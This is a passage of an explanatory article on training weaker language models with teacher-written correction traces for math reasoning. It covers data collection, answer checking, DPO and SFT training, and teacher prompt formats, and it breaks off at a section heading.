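# Teacher-model correction traces for language-model reasoning

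## What a correction trace is and why a stronger model writes it

A correction trace is a text in which a stronger language model marks the faulty step in a weaker model's solution, explains the error and rewrites the step. Researchers train the weaker model on these texts in the hope of improving its reasoning. Most of this work concerns mathematics, because a program can sort right solutions from wrong ones by checking the final answer.

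An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, print a short example. Courtney keeps marbles in jars. The first jar holds 80, the second holds twice as many, and the third, which she has only just begun to fill, holds a quarter as many as the first. How many marbles does she have? A weaker model answered in four steps:

- Step 1. With 80 marbles in the first jar, the second has 2 × 80 = 160.
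- Step 2. The third has 80 / 4 = 20.
- Step 3. Altogether that makes 160 + 20 = 180.
- Step 4. The answer is 180.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, read the problem and this solution and wrote the correction. It identified Step 3 as incorrect and explained that the sum leaves out the first jar. It then rewrote the solution from that step on, adding 80 + 160 + 20 to get the answer, 260.

The weaker model is the *student* and the stronger one the *teacher*. A *step* is one move in the argument, here one numbered line. The *prefix* is everything before a given point in the solution. Steps 1 and 2 form a correct prefix. Step 3 is the *first error*, the earliest wrong step, and a prefix that includes it is an error prefix. Step 4 is also wrong, but only because it copies 180 from Step 3, so a teacher that marked Step 4 would have missed the cause. Some researchers show the teacher a *reference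 solution*, a worked solution known to be correct. An and colleagues did not, and only checked afterwards that the correction ended in the known answer. The *correction trace* is everything the teacher wrote: the marked step, the cause of the error and the rewritten ending.

The marbles problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The other standard set is MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which has 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Both have long been too easy for frontier models. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, and leading models had passed 90% on MATH by 2024, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based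 AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark". *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Researchers in this field use the two sets because they still separate good from bad ways of training a small model.

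### Why the teacher is a different model

A model that could correct its own solutions would not need a teacher. An and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, but only 217 of its 2,696 failed solutions to MATH problems (8.0%) led to a correction with the right answer. The rate was 37.5% for failed solutions from LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and 26.9% for those from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The gap probably overstates the difficulty of self-correction itself. As An and colleagues point out, problems that defeat GPT-4 tend to be harder than those that defeat LLaMA-2-70B. Solutions to harder problems are harder to correct, whoever wrote them.

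They also tried a cheaper teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Of the 20 corrections they read by hand, nearly half were poor because the model had marked the wrong step or given an unreasonable explanation. The sample is small, but GPT-4 made these errors far less often. Even a stronger model can be unreliable, though. GPT-4 scored only 42.5% on MATH in 2023, so in the founding experiments it was often correcting solutions to harder problems that it could not have solved itself. Today's teachers are much further ahead of their students, and the 8.0% describes only one model from that year.

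### What the correction adds to simpler feedback

There are cheaper things to give a student than a correction trace. Applied to the marbles solution, they look like this:

| Signal | What the student receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the answer | 180 is wrong | Where the solution went wrong |
| Mark on each step | Steps 1 and 2 are right, Step 3 is wrong | Why Step 3 is wrong and what belongs there |
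| Fresh correct solution | A full derivation of 260 | Any connection with the student's own attempt |
| Correction trace | Step 3 is wrong because it drops the first jar; the total is 260 | A guarantee that the teacher is right |

Answer marks take almost no effort to produce, but they can reward bad reasoning, because a solution that reaches the right number by a wrong route gets full credit. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, discusses this weakness and studies step marks. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and training used the marks only up to the first incorrect step. With this cutoff, answer marks and step marks give the same information about a correct solution. Both also show that a flawed solution contains a mistake, but only step marks show where it is.

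In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained models to grade solutions, using the same solutions each time and changing only the kind of mark. Graders trained on marks for each step were clearly better at picking correct solutions out of a large pool. The experiment did not change the model that wrote the solutions, so it does not settle what a student gains from being shown its first error.

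The main alternative to a correction trace is a fresh correct solution, which a strong model can also write, but the student model may be unable to follow its approach. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small model copies from a solution it is given rather than working through it. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American invitational mathematics competition. The model scored 71.7% and 67.5% unaided, and 99.2% and 98.3% with a worked reference solution in its prompt. Shen and colleagues then excluded correct answers that relied on a necessary conclusion the model had taken from the reference without deriving or checking it. The scores fell to 75.8% and 73.3%, only four to six points above the unaided scores. One response included a question about where a count of 56 came from,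 but the model did not work it out and accepted the number because the reference solution contained it.

Another language model did the striking out, and Qwen3-4B read the solutions but did not train on them. The experiment therefore suggests a danger in fresh solutions but does not measure how much they harm a student that trains on them. A correction that starts from the student's own Steps 1 and 2 leaves less room for this kind of borrowing.

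A correction trace contains a correct solution, or at least the end of one, written by a stronger model. If a student improves after training on traces, the improvement may come from that text alone, in which case fresh solutions from the same teacher would have worked as well. Only a comparison with a copy of the student trained on an equal amount of fresh solutions can show whether the corrections themselves helped.

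### Two ways of training on the text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces text $y$ after prompt $x$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$ and adjusts $\theta$ to lower $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the target more probable. For the marbles trace, the prompt holds the problem and the flawed solution, and the target is the teacher's correction. An and colleagues computed the loss only on the target, so the student was trained to write the correction but not the 180 in the flawed solution.

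SFT raises the probability of good text but has no place for an example of bad text. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human judgements. It works on pairs: for one prompt $x$ there is a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$. For any text $y$, let

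$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset.

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student, usually taken after an earlier round of SFT, and is unrelated to a reference solution. So $g(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a text $y$ since that copy was made, and the loss falls when $g(y)$ rises for the preferred text relative to the rejected one.

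The number $\beta$ controls how far the student may drift from its frozen copy. Before training the two agree, so $g$ is zero for every text and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair drops to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$, but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, training therefore keeps moving the student away from its starting point long after it would have nearly stopped with a large one. The update from each pair is largest where the student has moved towards the rejected text, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

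The loss depends only on the gap between the two texts, so it can fall even when the preferred text becomes less probable, provided the rejected text's probability falls more.

The choice of pair determines what the student practises. In one kind of pair, the prompt is the marbles problem with Steps 1 and 2, the preferred text is the right Step 3, and the rejected text is the flawed one. DPO on this pair trains the student to take the right step at the first attempt. In the other kind, the prompt also includes the flawed Step 3, the preferred text goes back and fixes it, and the rejected text carries on to 180. This trains the student to repair an error it has already made. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses both kinds of pair, in that order, as separate training stages.

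### Making fewer errors and repairing them

Researchers hope that correction traces will teach the student to make fewer errors of the kind the teacher corrected and to repair those it still makes. They often state these two aims together. For example, *SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which applies DPO to corrections, is meant to help the student "avoid and rectify specific errors".

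These are separate claims, and a score on final answers does not distinguish them. A student that goes wrong on 40 problems in 100 and repairs 10 of them ends with 70 right answers, the same as a student that goes wrong on 30 and repairs none.

Testing whether a student makes fewer errors therefore differs from testing whether it repairs them. The first can be done by letting the student solve new problems from the beginning and checking its solutions for first errors. The second requires starting the student from an error prefix, such as the marbles solution up to 160 + 20 = 180, and seeing what it does next. Repair involves two abilities that need to be checked separately. *Error recognition* is correctly saying that the solution has gone wrong, or where. *Error recovery* is reaching a valid solution from there. A student can recover without recognising the error, for example by adding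 up the jars again and getting 260.

An and colleagues tested only whether their trained students could solve problems from scratch. The students wrote no corrections during evaluation, so the reported gains, such as a rise from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K for LLaMA-2-70B, are evidence of fewer errors but don't measure the ability to repair them. This is a little odd, because the students were trained to correct flawed solutions. If that practice helped them solve new problems, then something carried over from correcting to solving.

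A model that recognises more of its errors does not necessarily solve more problems. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compares four training methods on one student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Students trained with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, flagged 49.9% and 54.6% of their own wrong steps and solved 48.5% and 48.7% of the MATH problems, below the 50.4% the student solved before this training. Students trained with the paper's own two variants flagged 33.2% and 35.9% of their wrong steps but solved 51.0% and 51.7% of the problems.

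The differences in accuracy are small and come from a single student, and the methods used different training data. A low rate of flagged errors is hard to interpret on its own, because a student that has stopped making obvious mistakes may still make the ones that are hardest to notice. The comparison does show that accuracy and the rate of flagged errors can't be used as substitutes for each other.

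### From stored corrections to live ones

Since 2023, the main change has been whose errors the teacher corrects, and when. An and colleagues used a fixed stock of flawed solutions from several models. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues showed that SFT on correction traces is prone to a mismatch between the errors in the training data and those the student makes later (summarised in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*). They turned to *on-policy* training, which uses text the student has just produced. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the student attempts a task, the teacher replaces the first wrong step, and the student carries on from there. Shen and colleagues brought a similar loop into on-policy training in October 2026. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning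 Distillation*, published a month later, the teacher keeps the student's longest correct prefix, names the point where the reasoning first failed, and continues to the right answer.

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point of the student's own text, and the teacher writes no correction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correcting or Continuing?* that this can reinforce an error when the student's text already contains one. For example, once the student has wrongly written that 160 and 20 make the total, the teacher may well rate 180 as the most probable answer, even if it would have solved the problem correctly from the start.

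## Collecting flawed solutions to correct

Researchers first collect solutions that contain errors for the teacher to correct. They start from problems with known answers and let a model attempt each one several times. A program then keeps the attempts whose final answer doesn't match the known one. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail in different ways on others. An and colleagues collected flawed solutions this way, had GPT-4 correct them, and dropped the corrections with wrong answers, which left 12,523 training pairs from GSM8K and 6,306 from MATH.

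The solution must also be divided into steps so that the teacher can identify where it goes wrong. An and colleagues gave GPT-4 solutions with numbered steps. *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning* (Yao, Wang and Huang, 2024) treats each sentence as a step. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the model that looks for the error also decides how to divide the solution. Larger steps can discard more of the student's correct work. If the marbles solution had calculated the third jar and the total in one sentence, a teacher marking that sentence as wrong would have discarded the correct 80 / 4 = 20 along with the wrong sum.

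### What the answer check gets wrong

The check covers only the final answer, so it misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. In an example from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), some pupils asked for (−8) − (−5) take 5 from 8 and put a minus sign in front, which gives the correct −3 without any understanding of negative numbers. Language models do similar things. In a case from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 on the next line.

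Flawed reasoning behind correct answers can be common on hard problems. In a human check of 117 correct answers to competition problems, *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found sound reasoning behind only 49.6%. Solutions with wrong answers are still a much better source of errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models read one model's solutions to the 2026 AIME problems and found 0.17 fatal defects per solution where the answer was right and 2.31 where it was wrong.

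Having a model judge the reasoning doesn't reliably catch flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three judges on 720 solutions with inserted errors. Errors that left the final answer correct barely changed how often the judges accepted a solution. When only the final number was wrong, acceptance fell to 18% for one judge and 34% for another, so these two were mostly reacting to the final answer.

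Treating a correct solution as flawed is worse than missing a flawed one, because the teacher is then asked to find an error that isn't there and may invent one. Missing a flawed solution only makes the collection smaller. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that a rule-based checker can reject over trivial differences, such as (3, ∞) where the answer key has (3, +∞). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. A checker can also reject correct work because the answer key is incomplete or because the solution hit the length limit before giving a final answer.

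This matters more when the student is better. Gupta and Joshi report one checker that rejected 10.4% of correct solutions on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. If it graded 1,000 attempts by a student that is right 25% of the time, it would reject 26 correct solutions along with 750 flawed ones, so about 3% of the collection would be mislabelled. If the student were right 90% of the time, the checker would reject 94 correct solutions along with 100 flawed ones, and almost half the collection would be mislabelled.

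GSM8K largely avoids the problem because its answers are plain numbers. For more complicated answers, a language model can do the comparison. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and grade final answers, and the model's grades were nearly identical to human graders'.

### Whose errors to collect

The most direct source of flawed solutions is the student model itself, since its past errors are good predictors of its future ones. However, researchers have to sample again for every new student, and a good student rarely fails. The collection also goes out of date as the student learns, so some methods renew the corrections during training.

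An and colleagues instead used a pool of other models, from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4, and trained five different students on the resulting corrections. A pool also gives more varied solutions. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes students trained on critiques of 100 solutions to a single problem. The average score across six benchmarks was 42.2 when the solutions came from ten models, compared with about 38 when all 100 came from either of two individual models. The advantage may be smaller for correction traces across thousands of problems, since this experiment used critiques and only one problem.

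Researchers can also insert an error into a correct solution, as *LEMMA* (2025) does for part of its data. They then know where the error is, what kind it is and what the correct step is. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), each flawed solution contains exactly one inserted error, either in calculation or in reasoning.

The best evidence against using inserted errors comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), in which Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, they took 100 real errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial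 ones for the same place in the solution. At least 95% of the real errors appeared word for word among the artificial ones.

They then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the real ones, which came from a copy of itself trained only on correct solutions. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the rate fell from 83% to 20%. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

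A likely reason is that an inserted error usually falls where the student would have written the right step, so the student can detect it by its difference from that step. When the student makes its own error, the wrong step is the one it assigns the highest probability, so there is no such difference to detect. Consistent with this, when the models flagged an error but failed to fix it, they almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

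There is also evidence in favour of inserting errors, but it comes from pretraining, the first long phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added wrong steps to the pretraining data, each followed immediately by its correction. Accuracy on synthetic school problems rose from 78% to 94%, or to 91% with fake mistakes that took almost no effort to generate. In the same paper, however, fine-tuning an already pretrained model on errors gave no significant gain, and correction traces are normally used in fine-tuning.

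Errors from a pool of models probably fall somewhere in between. They are real errors, but a given student may never make some of them. A student that always remembers to count the first jar would learn little from the marbles correction. An and colleagues' students improved after training mostly on other models' errors, so such errors can be useful. But those corrections also included explanations and rewritten solutions, while Wu and colleagues' corrections contained only a stock phrase and the right step.

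### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Easy problems produce few errors, and very hard ones produce errors that the teacher can't fix. An and colleagues saw both effects when they sorted their MATH results by difficulty. The number of flawed solutions kept growing from level 1 to level 5, but the number of corrections that reached the right answer grew and then shrank, because GPT-4's success rate dropped sharply on the harder levels.

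They used this pattern to decide which problems to expand into new ones. A common way to enlarge a training set is to give a strong model existing problems as seeds, usually chosen at random, and ask it to write new ones like them. An and colleagues used only seeds that had already yielded a usable correction, so at least one model had failed on each problem and GPT-4 had corrected the failure. They call this "correction-centric evolution". GPT-4 wrote the new problems and answered each one three times. An and colleagues used the majority answer as the known answer and dropped any problem that got three different answers.

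With the extra problems, LLaMA-2-70B's score on MATH rose from 25.0% to 29.3%. Much of that gain could come from having more data, so the comparison with random seeds is more informative. With 10,000 seeds each, both kinds of expansion helped, but the correction-centred kind helped more. The new answers are less reliable than those in MATH because GPT-4 can easily make the same mistake in two of three attempts. A student that solves such a problem correctly is then marked wrong.

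Stronger teachers have since been able to correct solutions to harder problems. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, by Zhu, Wang and Shen, the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model. It produced at least one correction with the right answer for 62,740 (99.5%) of the 63,062 problems that the student had failed at least once. Its task was easier than GPT-4's, because it saw the known answer and wrote five corrections per problem. Even so, the teacher's ability was hardly a limit any more, and Zhu and colleagues concentrated instead on what the student could learn from.

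### Sorting failures by how they repeat

Their method starts with how a student fails over repeated attempts at the same problem. A student that gives the same wrong answer every time probably has a fixed misconception, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time may have no working method at all. Zhu and colleagues measure this with two numbers. The error rate $\alpha$ is the share of attempts with a wrong answer. The consistency $\kappa$ is the share of those wrong attempts that agree on the most common wrong answer. Together they place each problem in one of three modes, and each mode gets its own kind of correction:

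| Mode | Error rate $\alpha$ | Consistency $\kappa$ | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.6 or more | 0.8 or more | Attacks the misconception from several angles, such as a direct fix, another method or a new way of seeing the problem |
| Inconsistent | 0.6 or more | Below 0.8 | Supplies a full framework: what is given, what to find, equations, calculation, check |
| Sporadic | Above 0 but below 0.6 | Any | Keeps as much of the student's solution as possible and repairs only the error |

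Suppose a student attempts the marbles problem eight times and answers 260, 180, 180, 240, 180, 260, 180 and 180. The right answer is 260, so six attempts are wrong and $\alpha$ = 6/8 = 0.75. Five of the six wrong attempts give 180, so $\kappa$ = 5/6, or about 0.83. This is a stubborn failure, in which the student keeps leaving out the first jar. If the six wrong answers had been 180, 180, 240, 280, 100 and 320, $\kappa$ would be 2/6 and the failure would be inconsistent. If two of the eight attempts had been wrong, $\alpha$ would be 0.25 and the failure would be sporadic.

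Zhu and colleagues used five attempts per problem, so both numbers are coarse. A student that fails all five times counts as stubborn if four of its answers agree, but one that fails four times counts only if all four wrong answers agree. The sorting also relies on final answers, and different errors can lead to the same answer.

The share of failures that are stubborn probably depends on the kind of student. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from models whose extended reasoning can be switched on or off. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem agreed 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Agreement was also higher with reasoning on at both model sizes and on all five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues' students, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, are older models without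 such a mode, so newer students may well have a larger share of stubborn failures.

Once a problem has a mode, the teacher receives one of the student's flawed solutions. For a stubborn failure, this solution has the most common wrong answer; otherwise, it is a random wrong solution. The teacher writes five candidate corrections, each continuing from the student's correct prefix. An answer filter then removes candidates whose final answer is wrong.

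From the rest, the method picks the correction that the student would be most likely to write itself. Let $x$ be the problem, $p$ the correct prefix, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the tokens in the first eight sentences of the continuation. The score is the average log-probability of these tokens under the student before training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid x, p, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

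The score covers only the first eight sentences after the prefix because the difficult part comes at the start. Across 200 examples, the average log-probability per token was about −0.85 overall but fell to about −3.5 where the correction diverged from the student's solution, a drop in probability from roughly 43% to 3%. It recovered within about 25 tokens. Scoring the whole continuation would obscure the few tokens that separate a correction the student can follow from one it can't. For Llama, doing so lowered average accuracy from 79.0% to 77.3%.

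The controls bear directly on whether corrections do more than fresh solutions. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of each student on the same problems, with one text per problem from the same teacher, and averaged accuracy over GSM8K, MATH and three other sets of word problems:

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh correct solution | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Correction with the right answer, picked at random | 76.6% | 79.0% |
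| Correction with the highest score | 79.0% | 80.0% |

The selected corrections beat fresh solutions by 3.1 and 1.9 points, but random corrections beat them by only 0.7 and 0.9. For Llama, random corrections were slightly worse than fresh solutions on GSM8K and MATH. So at least half of the advantage came from choosing among candidates, which was not done for the fresh solutions. A fairer test would generate five fresh solutions per problem and pick the one with the highest score.

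Sorting failures into the three modes seems to matter even more. When Zhu and colleagues asked for a minimal repair of every failure, whatever its mode, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, three points below the students trained on fresh solutions. They take this as support for sorting failures by mode. It could also mean that minimal repairs are poor training text, and that a full framework for every problem, which they did not test, would have done as well without sorting.

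The method also depends on the teacher finding the first error, because the scored sentences begin there. A manual check found this boundary in the right place in 44 of 50 traces. Small misplacements had little effect. Shifting the boundary by one step in 12% of the problems with a correct prefix, then repeating selection and training, lowered DeepSeek-Math's average from 80.0% to 79.7%.

With 88,900 examples, the method averaged 79.7% for Llama and 80.6% for DeepSeek-Math, compared with 77.3% and 78.8% for LEMMA at the same size. On MATH, the hardest of the five sets, LEMMA scored 2.6 points higher for Llama and 1.8 points higher for DeepSeek-Math. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LEMMA's errors may suit MATH better, or that the answer filter left too few candidates on difficult problems. The filter removed almost no problems completely, so if it did cause the gap, it was probably by leaving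 only one or two corrections to choose from on hard problems.

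## Prompting the teacher to mark, explain and rewrite the faulty step

The prompt for a correction contains the problem, the flawed solution and instructions to the teacher. The instructions matter because a strong model can reach the right answer more easily by ignoring the student's work and solving the problem from scratch. The result would be a new solution labelled as a correction. A teacher can also mark the wrong step as faulty and still reach the right answer, and a filter that checks only the final answer doesn't catch this error.

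Here is an invented example, for illustration only. A tank holds 240 litres and is a quarter full. A pump adds 12 litres a minute, and a leak lets out 3 litres a minute. How many minutes does the tank take to fill? A student writes:

- Step 1. A quarter of 240 is 60, so the tank already holds 60 litres.
- Step 2. It needs another 240 − 60 = 180 litres.
- Step 3. The water rises by 12 + 3 = 15 litres a minute.
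- Step 4. Filling takes 180 / 15 = 12 minutes.
- Step 5. The answer is 12.

The first error is in Step 3. The leak drains 3 litres a minute, so the tank gains only 12 − 3 = 9 litres a minute and takes 20 minutes to fill.

### Four formats for the same correction

The oldest of four published prompts, by An and colleagues, has a single instruction: identify the incorrect step, explain why it is incorrect, and give the correct solution "starting from that step". Four worked examples follow. In one of them, James spends $2,000 on making a film and sells 50,000 copies at a profit of $9 each. The flawed solution gives his profit as $450,000, and the correction marks Step 4 because it leaves out the $2,000. After the examples come the new problem and its flawed solution, and the prompt breaks off at the label "Incorrect Step:" for the teacher to continue. For the tank, the complete correction would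 look like this:

```
Incorrect Step: Step 3.
Explanation: The leak removes water, so its 3 litres a minute
should be subtracted from the pump's 12, not added.
Correct Solution:
...
Step 3: The water rises by 12 - 3 = 9 litres a minute.
Step 4: Filling takes 180 / 9 = 20 minutes.
Step 5: The answer is 20.
```

The dots are part of the training text. They replace Steps 1 and 2 because An and colleagues thought a student would learn little from copying its own earlier steps.

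Yang and colleagues have the teacher restate the whole solution in XML, a format that puts named tags around each piece of text. Wherever the teacher finds an error, it adds a cause and a correction inside that step:

```
<Step1> A quarter of 240 is 60, so the tank already
  holds 60 litres. </Step1>
<Step2> It needs another 240 - 60 = 180 litres. </Step2>
<Step3> The water rises by 12 + 3 = 15 litres a minute.
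  <Cause> The leak removes water. </Cause>
  <Correction> 12 - 3 = 9 litres a minute. </Correction>
</Step3>
<Step4> Filling takes 180 / 15 = 12 minutes.
  <Cause> This uses the wrong rate from Step 3. </Cause>
  <Correction> 180 / 9 = 20 minutes. </Correction>
</Step4>
<Step5> The answer is 12.
  <Cause> This repeats the result of Step 4. </Cause>
  <Correction> The answer is 20. </Correction>
</Step5>
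<Answer> 20 </Answer>
```

This prompt tells the teacher to judge the steps "based on the problem and reference solution". The student corrects its own work using the same prompt without "and reference solution". In preference training, the teacher's correction is the preferred text and the student's is the rejected one, so the two texts come from models that differ in access to the reference solution as well as in ability.

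*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* divides the work between two prompts. Its students solve problems with tools, so each of their steps consists of a thought, a piece of code and the result of running it. With the first prompt, the teacher compares the student's answer with the known one, looks for the error and ends its response with a JSON object, a set of named fields that a program can read:

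```
{
  "is_correct": false,
  "error_analysis": "Step 3 adds the leak's rate to the pump's,
     but the leak removes water.",
  "correction_start_step": 3,
  "correction_suggestion": "Subtract 3 from 12."
}
```

The second prompt contains the teacher's analysis, the problem, the correct prefix and the faulty step. The teacher then writes one replacement step. For the tank, this might be the thought "The pump adds 12 litres a minute and the leak removes 3" and a line of code that subtracts 3 from 12. The student writes Steps 4 and 5 itself.

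Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, wrote the most detailed prompt of the four. They used it to build KMP-Bench, a test of AI tutors for mathematics up to the eighth grade of American schools. The teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, filled in eight fields in a fixed order:

| Field | Output for the tank problem |
|---|---|
| Analysis of each step | Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 is incorrect because the leak removes water. Step 4 is incorrect because it divides by the wrong rate. Step 5 repeats the wrong result. |
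| Analysis of the solution | Incorrect, because it treats the leak as a second pump. |
| Correct? | No |
| First error and reason | Step 3, which adds two rates that work against each other. |
| Number of that step | 3 |
| Corrected solution | Steps 1 and 2 exactly as the student wrote them, then 12 − 3 = 9, 180 / 9 = 20, and the answer 20. |
| Final answer | 20 |
| Number of steps | 5 |

The four formats differ in what the teacher knows and how much it writes:

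| Format | What the teacher sees besides the student's work | Errors it marks | What it rewrites | Can it report no error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | Nothing | One | Everything from the faulty step on | No |
| Tagged steps | Reference solution | All | Each faulty step | Yes |
| Two prompts | Final answer | The earliest | One step | Yes, if the final answer is right |
| Eight fields | Reference solution | The first, after judging every step | Everything from the first error on | Yes |

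Most of these choices rest on judgement. In *SMRC*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two correction prompts directly, but only to test whether the teacher should keep to the student's method. The evidence for the other choices is limited to stated reasons, single examples and two experiments on students' training data.

### Showing or hiding the reference solution

An and colleagues hid the answer and the reference solution from the teacher. This restricts the method to problems the teacher can solve, but it makes the answer filter more informative. If the prompt included the answer of 20 minutes, the teacher could write a poor explanation and still end with the right number. When the teacher reaches that answer without being given it, its reasoning is probably correct.

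Yang and colleagues show the teacher a reference solution to keep the corrections accurate, but they didn't compare their two versions using the same teacher. A reference solution should help most on problems that the teacher can't solve alone. However, the teacher can easily copy it, and a copied solution may have nothing to do with the student's attempt. Shi and colleagues guard against this by letting the teacher consult the reference solution but not return it as the correction.

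The teacher may also treat any departure from the reference as an error and invent a reason for it. *Student-Centered Distillation* contains an example, although its teacher saw only the known final answer. The question was which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. The student found that members of Deep Purple had received an Ivor Novello Award and gave that as its answer. The known answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The teacher marked the student's step as wrong because the band had not received the award for anything directly related to the song, but the question didn't require that.

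The replacement step then named the Hall of Fame before the student had searched for it. Nothing the student had found suggested the Hall of Fame, so the teacher had almost certainly taken it from the known answer. A student trained on this step would be practising a guess that happens to be right. Checking the final answer can't reveal the problem, because it matches the known answer. Mathematics problems usually have a single right answer, so a defensible answer is less likely to count as wrong, though a mistake in the answer key could have the same effect.

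### Letting the teacher find no error

Answer checkers sometimes reject correct solutions, so the teacher receives a solution with nothing to correct. An and colleagues tell the teacher only that the solutions "may contain errors", but they then require it to identify an incorrect step, and all their examples contain one. Given a correct solution, the teacher would have to invent an error or break the format.

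Shi and colleagues gave the teacher correct solutions as well as flawed ones, so it needed a way to report that a solution had no errors. If it answers "yes" in the third field, it skips the remaining fields. They also tell it not to count formatting problems in the final answer as errors, which should help when a checker has rejected a correct answer over notation. In Yang and colleagues' format, the teacher adds a cause and a correction only if it detects an error, so it can restate a correct solution without marking anything.

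The `is_correct` field in the two-prompt format offers less protection, because it depends on whether the student's final answer matches the answer key. If the key is wrong, the teacher still has to find an error in a correct solution.

### Analysing before judging

An and colleagues' format begins with the number of the faulty step, so the explanation that follows may end up defending a hasty choice.

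Something like this happened in one of the corrections they rated as poor. Tom, Tim and Paul have 152 photos altogether. Tim has 100 fewer than the total, and Paul has 10 more than Tim. How many does Tom have? The flawed solution correctly calculated 152 − 100 = 52 in Step 1, but Step 2 gave the 52 photos to Tom instead of Tim. GPT-4 marked Step 1 as the error. It explained that 100 fewer than the total was different from the total minus 100, although the two are the same. Its rewritten solution still reached the right answer, 38, so an answer filter would have kept the correction.

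A single case can't show that the order caused the mistake, since GPT-4 might have made the same one after a long analysis. Shi and colleagues put the analysis first to encourage thorough reasoning before the verdict. In the tank example, the teacher would have to check 240 / 4 and 240 − 60 before it could identify Step 3 as faulty.

The JSON object in the two-prompt format starts with the verdict, but the teacher can reason freely first because the object comes at the end of the response. Inside the object, the error analysis comes before the step number. Order probably matters less for teachers that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the teachers Yang and colleagues used.

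### Marking the first error or every error

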